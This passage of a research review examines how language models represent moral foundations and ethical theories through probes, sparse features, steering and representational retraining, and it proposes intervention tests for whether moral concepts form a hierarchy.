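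The choice of sanctity examples may also matter. The strange acts common in psychology experiments would stand out in any embedding, while sentences about guarding a holy place would share the theme of protection with sentences about care.

Instruction tuning is an unlikely explanation, since the OLMo models had none and most of the base models in the larger study isolated sanctity without it. Model size is harder to rule out, because the care–sanctity count came mainly from a model with about one billion parameters, far smaller than any of the 14.

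The result from Karami and colleagues is harder to reconcile with the others. In several mid-sized models, they found that a linear classifier could identify the moral foundations from the activations, most accurately in the middle layers. Activations from those layers also predicted how wrong people judged acts to be, and their structure resembled patterns of activity in the posterior cingulate cortex, a region towards the back of the brain. To study the hierarchy, they used representational similarity analysis, which measures how different each pair of examples is in the model and in another source, such as brain scans or a theory's predictions, and then correlates the two sets of differences.

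A model's distances can match a hierarchical template well even if the model has no hierarchy. In an example with 100 sentences, 20 for each of five foundations, the template sets the distance between two sentences at 0 if they share a foundation, 1 if they share only a larger group (individualizing or binding), and 2 otherwise. A model with no larger groups might have a distance of 0 within a foundation and 1 between any two foundations. Its distances would still correlate with the template at 0.82, entirely because both separate pairs within a foundation from pairs between foundations. To support the larger groups, the match would have to hold among pairs of sentences from different foundations.

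Karami's team also used a method that finds dimensions shared between two sets of data, and reported separate dimensions for the individual foundations and for their "higher-order abstractions". If the method is given the two larger groups, it can find a dimension that distinguishes them, just as a probe could find one that separates care and sanctity from the other three foundations. It would be more useful to compare the reported grouping with the other nine ways of dividing five foundations into a pair and a trio.

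Overall, the evidence leans against grouping sanctity with loyalty and authority in language models. There is weaker evidence on whether sanctity belongs with care or on its own.

### Sparse features with moral names

Yu and colleagues also looked for sparse autoencoder features that point in nearly the same direction as each foundation. They used existing autoencoders for four of the models and took the ten closest features in every fourth layer. For the two models they describe in most detail, the autoencoders have about 131,000 features in each layer. GPT-5.1 described each feature from the web texts that activated it most, with instructions not to force a moral reading. Three psychologists and two computer science students then checked the features with a moral label and corrected about 8% of cases.

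Some of the results look like parts of a moral concept. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one care feature responds to graphic descriptions of suffering, and another to the prevention of harmful misconduct. Others look more like topics:

| Assigned foundation | Description of the feature | Sample text |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Assistants and assistant job titles | An assistant professor at a university |
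| Authority | Mandated frameworks and guidelines | Official guidance on food safety |
| Fairness | The strength and quality of evidence in studies | Advice on screening adults for obesity |
| Sanctity | Health, immunity and protection from disease | How the body breaks down a drug |

An assistant professor has a place in a hierarchy, but mentioning one is not a judgment about obedience or respect. Grading medical evidence is likewise fair only in the sense of being impartial. The features had already passed a filter for closeness to a foundation's direction, so these examples suggest that the directions themselves encode a good deal of information about topic. The search found no confident feature for loyalty, which the researchers attributed to the limited sample of 50,000 web documents.

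The labels are not always consistent either. The study's text describes feature 90260 in layer 19 as a care feature that tracks emotional distress, but its table lists the same feature under authority, for organisational management.

### Probes for ethical theories

Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan (2026) studied categories other than foundations in *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models*. They used the ETHICS benchmark, which has separate sets of scenarios for deontology (duties and rules), utilitarianism (consequences), virtue, justice and commonsense morality. In six models with 4 to 72 billion parameters, they trained one linear probe per set to predict the correct answers, then tested each probe on the other four sets.

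In Llama 3.3 70B, probes tested on their own set reached about 95% accuracy for virtue and 84% for utilitarianism. Probes transferred unevenly between sets. One trained on deontology worked partly on virtue, while one trained on commonsense morality did little better than guessing on justice. Xu and colleagues argue that this unevenness rules out a single good–bad dimension, which would let every probe transfer about equally well.

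Their later checks weaken that argument because they showed that the probes depend partly on surface features of the benchmark's templates. If justice scenarios have their own sentence pattern, a probe trained on another set may fail on them even if the model represents moral judgements in all five sets along one dimension.

Uneven transfer does not show that the theory that transfers well sits above the other in a hierarchy. Suppose scenarios in set A can be judged only by a general feature, such as whether someone gets hurt, while set B contains the same feature and a stronger cue, such as a phrase that gives away the label. A probe trained on A learns the general feature and works on B, but a probe trained on B relies on the phrase and fails on A. Transfer then runs in only one direction, even though neither set of concepts includes the other.

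The probes also stayed confident when they were wrong, so confidence offers no warning that a probe has met the wrong kind of case. This affects a further result. Xu and colleagues scored the conflict between the deontology and utilitarianism probes as

conflict = |p₁ − p₂| × (the lower of the two confidences)

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities the probes give, and confidence is 2 × |p − 0.5|. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2, the confidences are 0.8 and 0.6, so the score is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. If one probe is at 0.5, the score is 0. The researchers sampled ten answers to each scenario and found that answers varied more where conflict was high. That is what competing moral considerations inside a model would produce. Hard scenarios could also produce it by confusing the probes and the model alike, as the researchers acknowledge.

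### What steering changes

Probes leave open whether a model uses what they detect. To test this, Yu and colleagues added each foundation's direction to the activation at the end of a prompt:

new activation = old activation + ρ × r × v

Here r is the typical length of activations in that layer, and ρ runs from −0.2 to 0.2, so the largest push is a fifth of that length. The prompts were statements from Atari and colleagues' revised questionnaire. A model that gives half its probability to a rating of 4 and half to 5 scores 4.5.

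In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation (97%), the researchers found a layer where pushing along a foundation's direction steadily raised the score for that foundation. This count is weaker evidence than it sounds, because they again kept only layers where the effect had the expected sign, then took the steepest. By the earlier arithmetic, 97% of random directions would also have the expected sign in at least one of five independent layers. The researchers also required a nearly straight-line response, but small pushes often produce one. Comparing the size of the effect with that of random directions would be more informative than the count.

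A direction that made a model agree more with everything would also raise the score for the matching foundation. To rule this out, a steering test has to show that the care direction raises the care score more than it raises the scores for the other foundations.

The effects varied considerably. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the effect for care was almost six times as strong as for authority. When the researchers instead used the sum of the ten closest sparse features, the effect for authority was nearly as strong as the earlier effect for care. They conclude that instruction tuning had submerged authority without erasing it. But using the summed features also lowered the model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with at most 0.6 for the plain direction, so part of the stronger effect may come from a larger disturbance to the model.

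Steering with the plain directions lowered exam scores by no more than 2.25 points in any of the 11 models tested, which suggests that it did not simply break them. One model, the instruction-tuned Qwen3, scored only 26% on four-option questions before steering. Guessing would give about 25%, so its score had little room to fall.

The study's best evidence comes from a different test, in which the researchers built a direction from authority to care and measured its effect on a 21-item version of Schwartz's values survey. Pushing towards care should raise universalism and benevolence and lower tradition and conformity. The researchers had already chosen the layer using the moral questionnaire, so they could not pick one that suited the survey. They also subtracted each model's average rating to remove any general tendency to agree.

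Across 14 models and six predictions, the change had the expected sign 76% of the time. However, two of the predictions concern broader categories that include the narrower values, so a model that matches one prediction will tend to match the others. Ten models matched at least five of the six predictions. If each model had a 50% chance of doing so, ten or more would succeed about 9% of the time. Mistral's base model matched none of the predictions, and its instruction-tuned version matched all six.

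Most of the effects were also small. At the strongest push in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, universalism rose by about 0.07 points and conformity fell by 0.24 on a six-point scale. Answers to a single question about political ideology moved towards liberal, as expected, in only four models. The researchers suspect that instruction tuning suppresses political answers. That could explain why the tuned Qwen2.5 models' answers did not move at all, but not why both Llama base models moved towards conservative.

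*The Straight and Narrow* (2026) probed moral foundations in English and Chinese, found that the two languages partly share representations in the middle layers, and extracted moral vectors that changed the model's behaviour. A direction that works in both languages can't depend on English spelling, but it could still depend on topic, which stays the same in translation.

Steering can therefore show that a direction affects answers. It provides much less support for a tree drawn over several directions. Suppose the care and fairness directions have a cosine of 0.26. Adding one unit of care to an activation automatically adds 0.26 units along the fairness direction, because

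(h + v₁) · v₂ = h · v₂ + v₁ · v₂

Steering towards care may therefore raise fairness scores, but steering towards fairness will shift care by the same 0.26. This spillover follows from the angle between the two directions, and it would occur whether or not the model had anything that corresponds to "individualizing". A researcher who clusters the directions and names the branching point is adding a category that the steering did not intervene on.

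### Changing the arrangement itself

Another approach is to retrain a model to rearrange its moral concepts and see how this affects its behaviour. Li, Teng and colleagues (2026) did this in *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* after finding that the existing arrangement was poor. They drew on prototype theory, which predicts that a good representation keeps opposed categories apart and preserves how typical each example is.

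Across 23 language models, the representations often failed to separate opposed moral categories or to preserve typicality within a category. Larger models and models at later stages of alignment training had the same problems. This need not contradict the success of labelled probes, because a probe can pick out one useful direction, while a comparison of whole vectors includes every difference in topic and style. The vignettes in Yu's study also described only violations, so its directions could not show whether a model separates kindness from cruelty.

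Li and colleagues then trained models in two ways on the same 251,334 human moral annotations. Ordinary training on answers taught the models to give the intended judgments but left the arrangement of categories largely unchanged. It also made the models more vulnerable to adversarial prompts, which disguise a harmful request. The second method adjusted the models' internal representations to match the categories in people's judgments, without training on answers. It improved explicit judgments less but made models of several sizes consistently more robust.

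This study provides the most direct evidence that the arrangement of moral concepts can matter for behaviour, and it also shows that correct moral answers are a poor guide to that arrangement. But retraining changes many things at once, so a useful control would train a model towards an equally orderly arrangement with the categories shuffled. If that model became just as robust, the human categories would not be the reason. The study's arrangement also consists of categories with typical and less typical members, rather than a tree with general concepts above specific ones.

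### An intervention for a parent and its children

To test a hierarchy, researchers need an intervention whose result depends on one concept falling under another. If "dishonesty" is the parent of "lying" and "fraud", the obvious test is to remove the dishonesty direction and see whether judgments about both lying and fraud change, then remove only the lying direction and see whether judgments about fraud stay the same.

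A simple average of two concept directions would pass this test. If lying points along (1, 0) and fraud along (0, 1), their average points along (0.71, 0.71). Removing that direction from lying leaves (0.5, −0.5), so lying loses half its squared length, and fraud loses the same amount. Removing the lying direction leaves fraud unchanged. The average of "lying" and "gardening" would behave the same way, although no concept covers both.

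Inheritance is harder to produce without a real hierarchy. If dishonesty includes lying, a new rule about dishonest acts should apply to lies, but a new rule about lies should not apply to every dishonest act. A researcher could tell a model that an imaginary town fines people 50 crowns for dishonest acts, then ask what happens to a resident who lied, one who forged a receipt and one who kicked a dog. Because the rule is invented, the model can't have learned the answers from its training text.

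The intervention would replace the activation at the word "dishonest" with the activation from an otherwise identical prompt that says "cruel". This is less likely to push the model outside its normal range than adding a large artificial vector, because the model produced the replacement activation itself.

| Test | If the model uses dishonesty as a parent | If it only associates the words |
|---|---|---|
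| Rule about dishonest acts | The fine applies to lying and forgery | The fine applies to lying and forgery |
| Rule about lies | The fine applies to lying but not forgery | The fine may spread to forgery |
| "Dishonest" swapped for "cruel" | The fine moves to kicking the dog | The fine moves to kicking the dog |

The rule about lies distinguishes the two explanations because association holds in both directions, while inclusion holds in only one. The swap then shows which activations carry the rule. Researchers would have to choose the layer using one set of concepts and test it on another, and compare the swap with one that uses an unrelated word. They would also need pairs that are strongly associated but in which neither concept includes the other, such as "crime" and "punishment". If a rule spread as readily between those as between pairs in which one concept includes the other, that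 would point to association.

A positive result would still not show whether the model applies a stored relation or works out the answer from the meanings of the words. In *Where Paths Split*, Yuan, Zhang and Kasneci suggest a way to investigate this further. They traced where a transformer's shared processing for different ethical frameworks splits into separate branches, then blocked the unwanted branches after the split without changing the earlier computation. This alone increased reasoning in the chosen framework.

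The corresponding experiment for dishonesty would look for shared processing of lying and fraud that later splits into separate branches. Blocking the branch for lying should stop the fine for lies but not the fine for forgery, and blocking the shared part should stop both but not fines for cruelty. The model should still be able to say what a lie is. If it can't, the intervention has removed the concept of lying as well as its link to dishonesty.
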